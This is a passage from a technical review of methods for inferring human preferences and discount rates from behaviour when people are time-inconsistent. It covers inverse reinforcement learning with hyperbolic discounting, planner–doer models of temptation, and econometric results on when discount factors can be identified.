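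In the last example from Evans and colleagues, a person goes to a donut store twice and takes the detour to a cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and attributes the detour to noise, so its predictions about what they will do next are vague. The full model favors the cafe, even though the person went to the donut store more often, but with a probability of only 0.59. This probability rises if the prior makes high noise less likely.

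### Leaving work to the last day

The two kinds of learner differ more when the person procrastinates. In the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues (2019) consider someone with ten days to do a task. Doing the task has a utility of −1, the reward comes one step later, and each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. The person waits until the last possible day and then does the work.

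The textbook compares a learner that assumes time-consistency with one that allows for naive hyperbolic discounting. Both update their estimates daily. With two days left, the first assigns almost all its probability to the reward being worth less than the cost of the work, so it predicts a 0.5% chance that the person will work at the last minute. The second predicts about 20%. Its estimate is no higher because it still assigns some probability to a consistent person who doesn't care about the task, and to one who discounts so steeply that they will never do it.

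When the person does the work after all, the learner that assumes consistent discounting has to revise its estimates drastically. It now infers a large reward, and extreme noise to explain why the person passed up a good option day after day. The other learner also raises its estimate of the reward but barely changes its estimate of the noise.

A model with naive discounting doesn't need noise to explain procrastination, because ordinary parameter values produce the whole pattern. For example, suppose a naive person has k = 2 and the reward is 4. On the first day, working immediately is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, while working tomorrow looks worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so they wait. They keep waiting for the same reason until the last day, when the reward has fallen to 3.2. Working is then worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07 and not working is worth 0, so they work. Rewards of 6 to 8 with k = 4 produce the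 same pattern. The learner can therefore be fairly confident that the person procrastinates but remain unsure how much they care about the task.

In a companion workshop paper, Evans and colleagues consider someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper but never does. Commenting takes one unpleasant day, with a utility of -1. The friend submits the paper eight days from the start, and once the comments are done, the person gains utility R for each day left until then. Until they are done, the promise lowers the person's utility by a tiny amount each day. A consistent person comments if R is above about 1/6, and otherwise never promises. A learner that assumes consistency must therefore infer that someone who promises and then stalls for a week cares little about the friend and also chooses very noisily. A learner that allows for naive discounting also infers a low R, but not as low,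 because impatience explains part of the delay.

### Comparing the model with human judges

To check whether these inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues compared them with people's judgments. They recruited hundreds of people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016), a project summary for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work. The researchers treated human judgment as the gold standard, at least for simple everyday situations.

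In the first experiment, Evans and colleagues showed 120 people either Alice's route or Beth's. Participants had already seen two episodes in which the same person seemed to prefer the cafe, and they knew that the person had accurate information. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. The temptation explanations were already on the list, so this experiment doesn't measure how readily people would think of them on their own.

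The second experiment is more informative on that point. Participants saw one route, with no earlier episodes and no assurance that Alice or Beth knew which shops were open, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. They mostly mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer donut store, or plain preferences, such as liking the second store better. Time inconsistency was the third most common explanation.

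The same three explanations scored highest for the model and for people. The model's scores come from the average likelihood of the route given each property, such as the person being naive or thinking the nearer store has less than a 15% chance of being open. Temptation scored lower because it requires a narrow range of utilities, as in the simplified grid. In the first experiment, the earlier episodes had largely ruled out the competing explanations.

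The third experiment used the three occasions with two donut visits and one detour, and 54% of the 50 participants inferred that the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues present this as close to the model's 0.59, and as evidence against the idea that people most value what they choose most often.

The paper reports the result as 54% plus or minus 7 and calls this a 95% confidence interval. But with 50 people, 7 percentage points is only one standard error. A 95% interval is roughly plus or minus 14, or from 40% to 68%, so the split of 27 to 23 is statistically indistinguishable from an even one.

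The two numbers are also hard to compare, because the 54% is a share of people and the 0.59 is a degree of belief. If all 50 people had shared the model's belief and named the more probable preference, all 50 would have said the cafe. The result is evidence against the view that nearly everyone judges preferences by counting visits, but it doesn't show that most people avoid doing so.

More fundamentally, the person in these pictures is fictional, so there is no true preference for the model to recover. The experiments test whether the model's inferences match those of human observers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this limit and list a better standard of evaluation as a priority for future work. According to Kumar, the project planned to use real-world data and compare the algorithms' inferences with people's own judgments of their preferences.

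### Inferring a discount function from when people switch

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, study a narrower problem. The learner already knows the rewards and has to infer only the discount function, from a record of when a person switches from one action to another. The setting is harder, though, because time is continuous and the state can be too.

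They interpret discounting as risk. Suppose a reward could vanish at any moment, at a constant rate that the person doesn't know. If the person's uncertainty about the rate follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, the chance that the reward survives until time t is

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^a

With a = 1 this is the usual hyperbolic curve, with k = 1/b. Schultheis and colleagues use values of a above 1, which keep the total value finite when there is no end date. The longer the person goes without losing the reward, the safer they think it is. At a = 3 and b = 1, the expected rate of loss is 3 at the start, 1 after two units of time and 0.3 after nine.

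The inference relies on the fact that, at the instant a person switches, the old action and the new one must be equally good. It goes as follows:

1. Guess a and b.
2. Solve the planning problem for that guess. A neural network approximates the value of each state at each time, and training adjusts it until it satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the recursions in the previous section.
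3. At each recorded switch, compute the values of the two actions and square the difference. The sum of these squares measures how badly the guess fits.
4. Train another network to estimate how the values would change with a and b, which shows in which direction to move the guess.

Schultheis and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, a person receives a steady income and chooses between spending it and investing it at a varying interest rate. In the other, they move along a line with a small reward nearby in one direction and a larger one further away in the other. For each task, the researchers generated switching times from known parameters, added noise, and computed the fit on a grid of 121 parameter pairs for investing and 225 for the line. The fit was best near the true parameters, and the estimated directions for improving it mostly pointed towards them. Because the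 data came from the same model the learner assumed, these results show that the calculation works, but not that people behave this way. The researchers left human experiments for future work.

The agent in this method behaves like the resolute agent described earlier, so it is also neither naive nor sophisticated. When it chooses at time t, it gives a reward at a later time τ the weight S(τ)/S(t). The relative weight of any two future dates therefore doesn't depend on t, and the agent never changes its mind about them just because time has passed.

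Schultheis and colleagues describe preference reversals in their simulations. In the investment task, the agent spends at first, when the risk seems high, and invests once it seems lower. But the agent could have written down this policy at the start and willingly followed it. A naive hyperbolic discounter, by contrast, plans to invest later and then spends when the time comes. The method would need a different planner in step 2 to infer anything about self-knowledge.

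### Computing cost and later work

Both methods require solving a planning problem for every candidate. In Schultheis and colleagues' tests, training took about 50 minutes for the investment task and 30 for the line, on eight processor cores. If each pair took 50 minutes, the 121-pair investment grid would take about 100 hours.

Evans and colleagues' planning problems are much smaller, but they have more unknowns. Planning by brute force takes exponentially longer the further ahead an agent looks. With three actions per step, ten steps make 59,049 possible sequences. The textbook stores each result for reuse, so the time grows only polynomially with the number of states and steps. Reuse doesn't reduce the number of candidate agents, which multiplies with every new unknown. The ten-day procrastination example has 8 possible rewards, 5 noise levels and 5 values of k, which makes 200 agents.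 Four restaurants with an immediate and a delayed utility each, at ten values apiece, would make 100 million combinations before discounting was included. Uncertainty about facts adds even more computation, because the agent must then plan for everything it might find out.

The lack of realistic applications is a bigger gap than the computing time. Evans and colleagues used small grids and short problems with invented people, and Schultheis and colleagues used simulated data. Besides these two papers, Skalse and Abate name only one earlier IRL paper that considers hyperbolic discounting, by Chan, Critch and Dragan in 2019. They note that none of the three papers formally analyses how much of the reward function its method can identify.

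Much of the later work applies joint inference to other human limitations. The textbook itself adds a planning horizon to the unknowns. In its example, a person can have chocolate every time or try an unknown option, which they think has a 30% chance of always giving champagne, worth 20. Someone who plans well and has two turns will refuse to try it only if chocolate is worth more than about 9. With ten turns, exploring is more valuable, so refusing implies that chocolate is worth more than about 16. But if the person looks only one turn ahead, refusing implies a value above 6 in either case. A learner that ignores short-sightedness will overestimate how much this person likes chocolate, and the error grows with the number of turns.

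Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer people's goals together with how much computation they put into each decision. They use more realistic data, including things people said and moves from human chess games. Their models predicted behaviour at least as well as softmax models, and the inferred budgets correlated with the chess players' skill. By 2026, researchers had also built methods to infer the limits of someone's memory from their route through a simulated space.

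An estimate of a chess player's budget can be checked against their rating, but no comparable public score measures how well someone foresees their own lapses. All of these methods also require a researcher to specify the form of the bias in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) explores learning it from data instead.

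## Models with separate rewards for the planner and the doer

Every agent so far has had a single reward function, and its lapses have come from how it discounts. In Shefrin and Thaler's model, lapses can instead come from the planner and the doer wanting different things. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Alexander Peysakhovich of Facebook AI Research builds a planning model on this idea and tries to infer both sets of preferences from behaviour.

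Peysakhovich borrows the psychologists' terms "system 1", for fast and automatic thinking, and "system 2", for slow and deliberate thinking. Each system has its own reward function (r1 and r2) and its own discount factor (γ1 and γ2), with γ1 smaller than γ2. System 2 chooses the action, subject to a control cost of ψ for every unit of reward that system 1 loses when the action isn't the best one for system 1. The systems are two terms in a formula, so saying that one of them "chooses" is shorthand.

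### The donut and the kale smoothie

Suppose someone on a diet is choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while system 2 values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1.

If they choose a snack to eat now, the donut is worth −1, with no control cost. The kale is worth 1 − ψ, because system 1 loses one unit. They choose the kale if ψ is at most 2.

When they choose today what to eat tomorrow, each system discounts its own rewards by one step. The donut is worth −γ2 and the kale is worth γ2 − ψγ1, so they choose the kale if ψ is at most 2γ2/γ1. With Peysakhovich's values of γ2 = 0.99 and γ1 = 0.6, this bound is 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 will therefore eat a donut today and commit to kale for tomorrow if they can.

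This is a preference reversal, even though both systems discount exponentially. It happens because system 1's preference for the donut shrinks faster with delay than system 2's preference for the kale. For a snack t steps away, the bound on ψ is 2 × 1.65^t, so someone with ψ = 5 will commit to kale only if they decide at least two steps ahead. If the discount factors were equal, the bound would be 2 at every delay and there would be no reversal.

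### Where the control cost comes from

Economists had already modelled temptation as a cost of having an option available. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who first chooses a menu and later chooses from it. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max(u + v) − max(v), with both maxima taken over the options in A.

Here u ranks the options when the person can commit to one in advance, and v measures how tempting each one is. The person picks the option with the highest u + v, and self-control lowers the person's utility by the gap in v between the most tempting option and the chosen one.

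The donut example fits this formula with u = r2 and v = ψ × r1. If ψ = 1.5, a menu with only kale is worth 1, a menu with both snacks is worth −0.5, and a menu with only the donut is worth −1. The person would choose kale from the menu with both snacks, but would give up as much as 1.5 units to have the donut removed from it.

Choices from a menu reveal only u + v. Someone who isn't tempted and likes kale a little more than donuts would make the same choice, but would pay nothing to remove the donut. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if a tempted person sometimes resists, their preferences between menus determine both u and v, apart from the zero points and a common unit. If the person always gives in, u and v have separate units, so the strength of the temptation can't be compared with that of the commitment preference.

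Bénabou and Pycia show in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control* that the same preferences between menus also fit a person who loses no utility by resisting temptation but sometimes gives in. With ψ = 1.5, this person would eat the donut 75% of the time, so the expected utility is again 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5. To distinguish this person from one who always resists but loses utility by doing so, a learner also has to see what the person chooses from the menu.

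*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) derives a similar cost from a game between a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which cares only about the current period. The long-run self can change a short-run self's preferences, but doing so lowers the utility of both. The two kinds of self agree about what is good within a period and differ only in how much they care about the future. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game reduces to a single optimisation problem that includes a control cost. In their applications the solution is generally unique, whereas models of quasi-hyperbolic agents can have many equilibria.

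Their model predicts that people will spend all of a small cash windfall but save more of an unexpected bank deposit. When people decide today how much to withdraw for tomorrow, today's short-run self can't spend the money, so self-control takes almost no effort.

However, Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, found that a completely short-sighted self makes predictions too sensitive to timing, so that even adding periods with nothing to decide can change them. The problem goes away if the short-run self looks ahead a little. Peysakhovich's system 1 also looks ahead, has its own reward function, and can be used in any Markov decision process.

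### What system 1 expects

In the earlier sections, "naive" and "sophisticated" described what a person expects of their later selves. Peysakhovich uses them to describe what system 1 expects of system 2. A naive system 1 assumes the person will act on its preferences from the next step onwards. A sophisticated system 1 correctly predicts what the person will do.

Suppose a person can stop or go, and if they go, they can again stop or go. Going twice leads to the donut, and stopping is worth 0 to both systems. Let ψ = 0.5. At the second step, stopping has a control cost of 0.5 and the donut is worth −1, so the person stops. The two versions differ at the first step:

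- With a naive system 1, stopping immediately takes away a donut that system 1 expects one step later, which costs 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Going on and stopping later costs 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The person stops immediately.
- With a sophisticated system 1, there is no donut to lose, because system 1 knows the person will stop at the second step anyway. Stopping early has no advantage.

This difference shows up in the routes that Peysakhovich's agents take through a grid containing a donut and a kale smoothie, with ψ = 5. Both versions start in the corner and detour around the donut to reach the kale. The agent with a sophisticated system 1 passes exactly one step from the donut, while the agent with a naive system 1 takes a much wider detour.

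The naive agent incurs a control cost for every step it takes away from the donut, because system 1 expects to have to walk back. If the donut is n steps away, this cost is 5 × (0.6^n − 0.6^(n+2)). The cost is 1.92 at one step away, which is more than the kale is worth, but only 0.25 at five steps.

The naive version is an ordinary planning problem in which the reward is r2 minus the control cost and the discount factor is γ2. Its choices depend on when it has to make them, but it never abandons a plan. The sophisticated version is time-inconsistent. It chooses the action with the highest Q2 + ψQ1, where Q1 and Q2 are the two systems' values for an action. The balance between them shifts towards system 2 as rewards get further away.

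If both systems have the same rewards and γ1 = 0, the sophisticated version is the same as the sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent from earlier, with β = 1/(1 + ψ), and has the same problems. Peysakhovich computes its policy by repeatedly updating the values of each state. This doesn't always converge when the decision process is finite, although Peysakhovich states that it does. For example, a task might give a reward of −1 now and 3 one step later, with γ2 = 0.9 and ψ = 1. Doing it now scores −2 + 2.7 = 0.7. Waiting scores 1.53 if the agent will do it at the next step, and 0 if it never will. The agent therefore prefers to wait if it will do the task at the next step, and to do it now if it otherwise never will, so the algorithm keeps switching between the two. This problem doesn't seem to have arisen in the donut grid.

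### Inferring two reward functions

To test whether a learner can recover both systems' preferences, Peysakhovich sampled 50 trajectories from each version of the grid agent. The trajectories could start on any square except the two with snacks. The agents chose moves by the softmax rule with α = 100, so an agent that valued one move at 0.05 more than another would choose it more than 99% of the time.

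Peysakhovich then fitted three models to each dataset: a rational agent with one reward function, an agent with a naive system 1, and an agent with a sophisticated system 1. All three used the true discount factors. Peysakhovich fitted them by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that made the observed moves most probable. The fitting was slow, and methods that improved a single guess in small steps got stuck on poor answers. Peysakhovich therefore used differential evolution, which keeps a population of guesses and combines them to make new ones.

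| Model the learner assumes | Data from naive version | Data from sophisticated version |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, one reward | Wrong: the person likes donuts | Wrong: the person likes donuts |
| Naive system 1 | Right: only system 1 likes donuts | Wrong |
| Sophisticated system 1 | Right order of preferences | Right: only system 1 likes donuts |

The rational model wrongly infers that the donut has a positive reward, because agents that start close to the donut eat it and a consistent agent would do so only if the reward were positive. An assistant using this model would offer a donut to someone who had no snack, and leave them worse off by system 2's standard. The two-system models can also learn from the detours. Someone far from the donut can take a detour to keep it out of reach, which is much like choosing a menu, while someone next to it can only choose from the menu they have.

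Based on these results, a designer who doesn't know which version is true should assume the sophisticated one. Peysakhovich thinks the naive one is more psychologically plausible but considers the question open. I wouldn't put much weight on the asymmetry, since it comes from one grid with one set of parameters.

The experiment also leaves out the obvious alternative, a hyperbolic learner with one reward function. Evans and colleagues' sophisticated agent makes similar detours with only one set of preferences.

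The printed formula for the sophisticated agent's action values omits ψ, although the planning algorithm includes it. An implementation that followed the formula would in effect set ψ to 1, and its agent would take the kale even with the donut in front of it. ψ only ever multiplies r1, so doubling system 1's rewards and halving ψ leaves behaviour unchanged, and the two can't be inferred separately from behaviour.

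### A fixed standpoint for welfare

Gul and Pesendorfer point out that in Strotz's model of successive selves, removing an option can never be a clear improvement, because the self who would have chosen it is worse off. In the two-system model, system 2 has the same reward function throughout, so there is a single answer to whether removing an option helps the person. Peysakhovich considers this a major advantage, but it depends on assuming that system 2's reward is the person's true one, which no trajectory can confirm.

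Even then, someone must decide whether the effort of resisting counts toward a person's welfare. The person with ψ = 1.5 eats the kale whether or not the donut is hidden, so hiding it raises their welfare by 1.5 units if welfare includes control costs, and not at all if welfare is r2 alone.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, take the same standpoint on users of online platforms. In their model, system 1 sometimes moves the user on to the next item before system 2 can decide whether to leave. Suppose a user wants five items on average, each worth 1.5, and every item takes time worth 1. If system 1 takes over after half of all items, the average session lasts six items and the user gains 1.5 on average. At 70%, the average session lasts 7.3 items and the gain falls to 0.17. At 75%, the expected gain is negative, so system 2 never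 opens the app. A platform that measured success by session length would therefore see its results improve until the user quit.

### Evidence from people

Nobody appears to have fitted Peysakhovich's model to human trajectories. In the closest follow-up, *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) combine choices with ratings to separate an item's lasting value, which they call enrichment, from its temptation. They assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. The ratings serve the same purpose as menu choices in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

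Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on MovieLens, a dataset of 32 million real film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered and turned down, so they simulated those choices, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. They then used the fitted model to simulate 50 rounds of viewing, and their recommender gave the simulated users more enrichment than recommenders based on ratings or clicks alone. This shows that the method helps if people behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't test whether real people behave that way.

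*Measuring self-control problems* estimates temptation by fitting a saving model to households' liquid and retirement wealth at different ages in the US Survey of Consumer Finances. Retirement savings are informative because they are hard to spend on impulse, which gives a tempted person an extra reason to hold them. The estimated degree of temptation is significantly positive, and the model fits the data better with temptation than without it. However, these estimates describe how strongly spending tempts people in general, not what a particular person's two systems value.

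The form of the control cost is also uncertain. For simplicity, Peysakhovich makes it proportional to system 1's loss from not getting its favorite available option. Fudenberg and Levine (2006) argue that it should rise faster than that, citing experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist while their minds were busy. If it does rise faster, a learner's inferences would change, because an option nobody picks could affect the choice between the others. Suppose system 2 values kale at 1, a cookie at 0 and a cake at −10, while system 1 values them at 0, 1 and 2. If the cost is 0.8 times the square of system 1's loss, the person chooses kale over the cookie, but switches to the cookie when the cake is also on offer. If the cost is 0.8 times the loss, they choose kale both times.

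Studies of the brain conflict on whether self-control is aversive in this way. *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* reports that people who are more inclined to avoid mental effort have less effective self-control, and concludes that exerting control is itself aversive, beyond the reward forgone. A preregistered replication, *Can we have a second helping?*, favours treating self-control as simple value-based choice, or as automatic and effortless. That would be evidence against two competing systems in the brain, but weaker evidence against the model's predictions, because Q2 + ψQ1 could equally describe a single valuation that weighs two considerations.

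In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their model mixes policies with different planning horizons, and the mix depends on the situation. In episodes it hadn't seen, it predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. The inferred depth of planning also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity. But all the policies share one reward function, so the model can represent a person who plans less far ahead in some situations, but not one whose planner and doer have different rewards.

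## Whether trajectories reveal how steeply a person discounts

Peysakhovich gave each learner the true discount factors. Nobody knows these for a real person, and a learner can't infer them from choices alone. We couldn't tell the torn smoker from the contented one by a single choice, and the same problem arises in general, because for any β and δ a learner tries, some set of utilities reproduces the person's choice probabilities exactly.

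Econometricians call a quantity "identified" if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. John Rust showed in 1994 that the discount factor isn't identified under exponential discounting, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 how much extra information a learner would need to identify it. Abbring and colleagues extended Rust's result to sophisticated agents with quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

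### Why any discount factors fit

The proof works backwards from the last period. Suppose someone can spend Saturday hiking or at home. When they are fit they hike 90% of the time, and when they are unfit, 50%. On Friday they can exercise, which makes them fit for Saturday, or rest, which leaves them unfit. They exercise half the time. Choices reveal only differences in utility, so the learner sets the utility of staying home and of resting to 0. With α = 1 and one step per day, the calculation goes as follows:

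1. Saturday has no future, so the log odds of hiking equal its utility, which is 2.2 when the person is fit and 0 when they are not.
2. Those utilities give the value of starting Saturday in each condition. Under softmax this is minus the logarithm of the probability of staying home, or 2.30 when fit and 0.69 when unfit. Being fit is therefore worth 1.61 more.
3. On Friday, the log odds of exercising are u + βδ × 1.61, where u is the immediate utility of exercising. The person exercises half the time, so the log odds are 0 and u must be −1.61βδ.

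The learner can now pick any βδ. Exercising has a utility of −1.61 if βδ is 1 and −1.07 if βδ is 0.665, and both predict exactly the same behaviour. For Thursday, the learner repeats the third step. β and δ determine what the future is worth, and whatever the future can't explain becomes Thursday's utility. Each pair of discount factors therefore gives exactly one set of utilities. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes exact choice probabilities. Abbring and colleagues prove that the result also holds when there is no last period.

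A Bayesian learner that puts no restrictions on utilities will therefore base its conclusion about β and δ on its prior, however long it observes the person. Abbring and Daljord (2019) write in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that many economists avoid the problem by fixing the discount factor at a plausible number such as 0.95. They object that this often lacks any economic justification, since estimates of discounting vary a lot between settings and populations.

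Unless the learner sets one action's utility to 0, a single reward function can fit the behaviour under every β and δ. Rawat and Rust point out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability always reproduces the behaviour. For someone who smokes on nine occasions out of ten, smoking gets a reward of −0.11 and abstaining gets −2.30. With α = 1, every situation then has a value of exactly 0, so the person has no reason to care which one comes next. The model therefore predicts the smoking perfectly however much weight the person puts on future consequences such as lung cancer.

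Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) shows more broadly that IRL can't separate a person's reward function from their "planner" using behaviour alone. Here "planner" means whatever rule turns a reward function into behaviour, not what Shefrin and Thaler mean by it. A person's actions fit a perfect planner rewarded for exactly those actions, but also a planner that always does the worst thing and has the opposite reward. The paper also shows that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because degenerate pairs like these are about as simple as any. The econometric result fixes the form of the planner and leaves only two numbers open, but even those can't be recovered.

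### What an exclusion restriction adds

The usual remedy is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable changes future payoffs but not the current one. The weather forecast could be that variable in the hiking example. Suppose the person exercises indoors, the forecast is always right, and rain closes the trail, so being fit adds nothing on a wet Saturday. The person exercises on 50% of Fridays before a sunny Saturday and on 26% of Fridays before a wet one, a difference of 1.07 in log odds. Exercise feels the same on both kinds of Friday, so the whole difference must come from the future payoff, and βδ = 1.07/1.61 = 0.665.

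The estimate depends on exercise feeling the same under both forecasts. If a sunny forecast put the person in a better mood for the gym, the learner would wrongly attribute some of the extra exercise to patience. The forecast also has to matter to the person. Someone who never hikes, fit or not, would exercise equally often under both forecasts, so the learner could not estimate βδ from their choices.

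Estimating βδ also requires knowing how the random part of choice is distributed. The value of α cancels out of the calculation only if it is the same on both days. If α were twice as high on Friday as on Saturday, the learner would estimate βδ at twice its true value. Abbring and Daljord cite a stronger result by Norets and Tang, which shows that with almost no assumptions about the distribution of the shocks, every discount factor from 0 to 1 fits the data.

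Applied economists had been using this kind of argument informally for years. Abbring and Daljord mention studies of green technology that relied on regulations affecting later expenses but not current ones, and a study of game consoles that relied on the expected quality of future games. A study of where people choose to live used a neighbourhood's past quality as the excluded variable, since it helps predict how the neighbourhood will change but residents enjoy only the present quality.

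IRL models often contain exclusion restrictions too, though their designers rarely call them that. In Evans and colleagues' street grid, walking along a street has the same immediate utility whichever restaurant it leads to, and a donut is worth the same on every visit. Their learner can get information about discounting from a route only because of these assumptions. If every step on every street could have its own utility, Alice's walk past the donut store would fit any discount rate.

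#### When one restriction isn't enough

Even for an exponential discounter, one exclusion restriction can leave more than one possible value for the discount factor δ. Suppose a change in an excluded variable makes an action worth 1 unit more tomorrow and 1 unit less the day after, so that the log odds change by δ − δ². If the learner measures a change of 0.21, δ could be 0.3 or 0.7. Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set, as long as values very close to 1 are ruled out. It gives a unique answer in some important cases, such as deciding when to replace an engine, where the replacement erases the effects of earlier choices. A second restriction can eliminate false solutions, because the true discount factor has to satisfy both.

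Magnac and Thesmar proposed a restriction that does give a unique answer, but it applies to what they called the "current value" of an action. This is the difference in value between taking the action now and taking a reference action now, if the person then takes the reference action next time and chooses freely after that. The restriction requires this difference to be the same in two known states. Since the difference includes later rewards, it's hard to think of a real situation in which anyone could be confident that the restriction holds. Abbring and Daljord found that applied papers often cite the result as though the restriction applied to current utility, which is a different and much more natural assumption.

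Exclusion restrictions also make the model testable. It would otherwise fit any choices, but under these restrictions there may be no discount factor that fits. If the person in the hiking example exercised more often before wet Saturdays, βδ would have to be negative, and the learner should conclude that one of its assumptions is wrong.

### Separating β from δ

Friday's choices reveal only βδ, the weight a person on Friday gives to Saturday's rewards. This product is 0.665 both for someone with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 and for someone with β = 0.95 and δ = 0.7. With more restrictions on Friday's utilities, the learner would only measure the same product again. To tell these two people apart, the learner needs a choice made at least two steps before the reward.

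Suppose the gym is closed on Friday in some weeks, so anyone who wants to be fit for Saturday must exercise on Thursday. Exercise is equally unpleasant on both days.

| | β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 | β = 0.95, δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a reward one day away | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Weight on a reward two days away | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Exercises on Friday, sunny Saturday ahead | 50% | 50% |
| Exercises on Thursday, sunny Saturday ahead | 49% | 42% |
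| Exercises on either day, wet Saturday ahead | 26% | 26% |

The forecast changes the first person's log odds by 1.07 on Friday and 1.02 on Thursday. Dividing the Thursday change by the Friday change gives δ = 0.95, and dividing 0.665 by δ gives β = 0.7. For the second person, the Thursday change is only 0.75, which gives δ = 0.7.

Even in this example, which is about as favourable as one can be, the learner would need around 6,000 observations of each combination of day and forecast to estimate the first person's δ with a standard error of 0.05. If the value of being fit were known exactly, the same data would give an estimate of βδ with a standard error of about 0.02.

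Real problems are harder because people usually have a choice to make in the middle period as well. Abbring and colleagues work through the general three-period case. An exclusion restriction in the second period gives βδ, as it did on Friday. A restriction in the first period gives an equation with three terms:

response = βδ × A + (βδ)² × B + βδ² × C

The learner can calculate A, B and C from the choice and transition probabilities. The first two terms contain β and δ only as a product, so everything the data reveal about how to split the product comes from the third. Solving the two equations gives a single answer, unless C is zero or the person didn't respond at all in the second period. (The paper's printed formula for δ has the wrong sign on one of its terms, so it's safer to solve the equations directly.)

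To calculate these terms, the learner must know what the person expects to do in the second period. For a sophisticated person, this is what they later do, which the learner can observe. The method doesn't work for naive people, because their later choices don't reveal what they expected to do.

#### How many solutions there can be

With longer horizons, the equations become polynomials of higher degree, and more than one pair of discount factors can satisfy them. Abbring and colleagues show that with T periods and one exclusion restriction at each of times ta and tb, at most (T − ta)(T − tb) pairs can fit. With βδ and δ as the unknowns, each additional period between a restriction and the end raises the degree of its equation by one. The bound then follows from Bézout's theorem: two curves of degrees m and n cross at most mn times unless they share a whole piece.

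With ten periods and both restrictions in the first, the upper bound is 81 solutions. With no last period, it is J², where J is the number of states. The true number may be much smaller. But the exception about shared pieces matters in practice, because two restrictions in the next-to-last period give the same curve. Both determine only the product βδ, so infinitely many pairs of β and δ fit.

#### How precise the estimates are

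Abbring and colleagues simulated a three-period problem with six states, setting β to 0.80 and δ to 0.50. When they used the exact choice probabilities, the method recovered both values. They then generated 100 datasets of a million people each and estimated β and δ from each dataset. The estimates spread out along the curve βδ = 0.4 but stayed comparatively close to it. A million people were therefore enough to estimate the product fairly well, but not to separate present bias (β) from ordinary discounting (δ).

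They also fitted an exponential model to present-biased choices from the same simulation and got a δ of 0.40. A learner that assumes consistent discounting will therefore tend to estimate the discount factor as βδ, which gives the next period the right weight but later periods too little. In this case, a reward three periods away would get a weight of 0.064 instead of the true 0.1.

The same paper applies the method to household purchases of margarine. The exclusion restriction is that the price of a rival brand doesn't affect how much someone enjoys the brand they buy today. The rival's price can still affect their choice, because today's prices help predict future ones and buying a brand makes people more loyal to it. With four brands and 30 price levels there are 120 states, so two restrictions could leave as many as 14,400 solutions. There are about 3,400 usable restrictions in the data.

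An earlier analysis of these purchases assumed exponential discounting and estimated δ at 0.41 per week. At that rate, a payoff four weeks away would get less than 3% of the weight of an immediate one. If shoppers are present-biased, 0.41 could instead be close to βδ, and δ itself could be much higher.

The present-bias estimates that might settle this aren't public. The text dates from May 2020, and Daljord, who had computed the results, died the following month. His co-authors posted the paper in July 2025 without the estimates, because they could no longer access the processed data and nobody had cleared the results for release. The introduction still reports that β and δ were hard to separate in this application too.

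### Counting equations

Fang and Wang had already tried to identify all three discount parameters, β, δ and believed β. The 2015 version of their paper uses exclusion restrictions to study women's decisions about having a mammogram, and reports evidence of both present bias and naivety. According to its main theorem, almost every dataset the model can generate identifies all three parameters if there are enough exclusion restrictions.

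Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that the theorem is empty. The proof starts with more equations than unknowns, so under certain conditions the equations have no solution for almost all conceivable datasets. Fang and Wang reasoned that since the model generated the data, the true parameters must be the only solution. But the datasets that the model can generate are among the rare exceptions, and the proof doesn't establish how many solutions the equations have for those datasets.

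The comment illustrates the problem with two unknowns and three measurements, each equal to the sum of the unknowns. There are more equations than unknowns, and the model rules out most sets of three numbers. But if all three measurements are 5, the unknowns could be 1 and 4, or 2 and 3, and measuring the sum again won't help. Similarly, data from the next-to-last period determine the product of β and δ but not their separate values.

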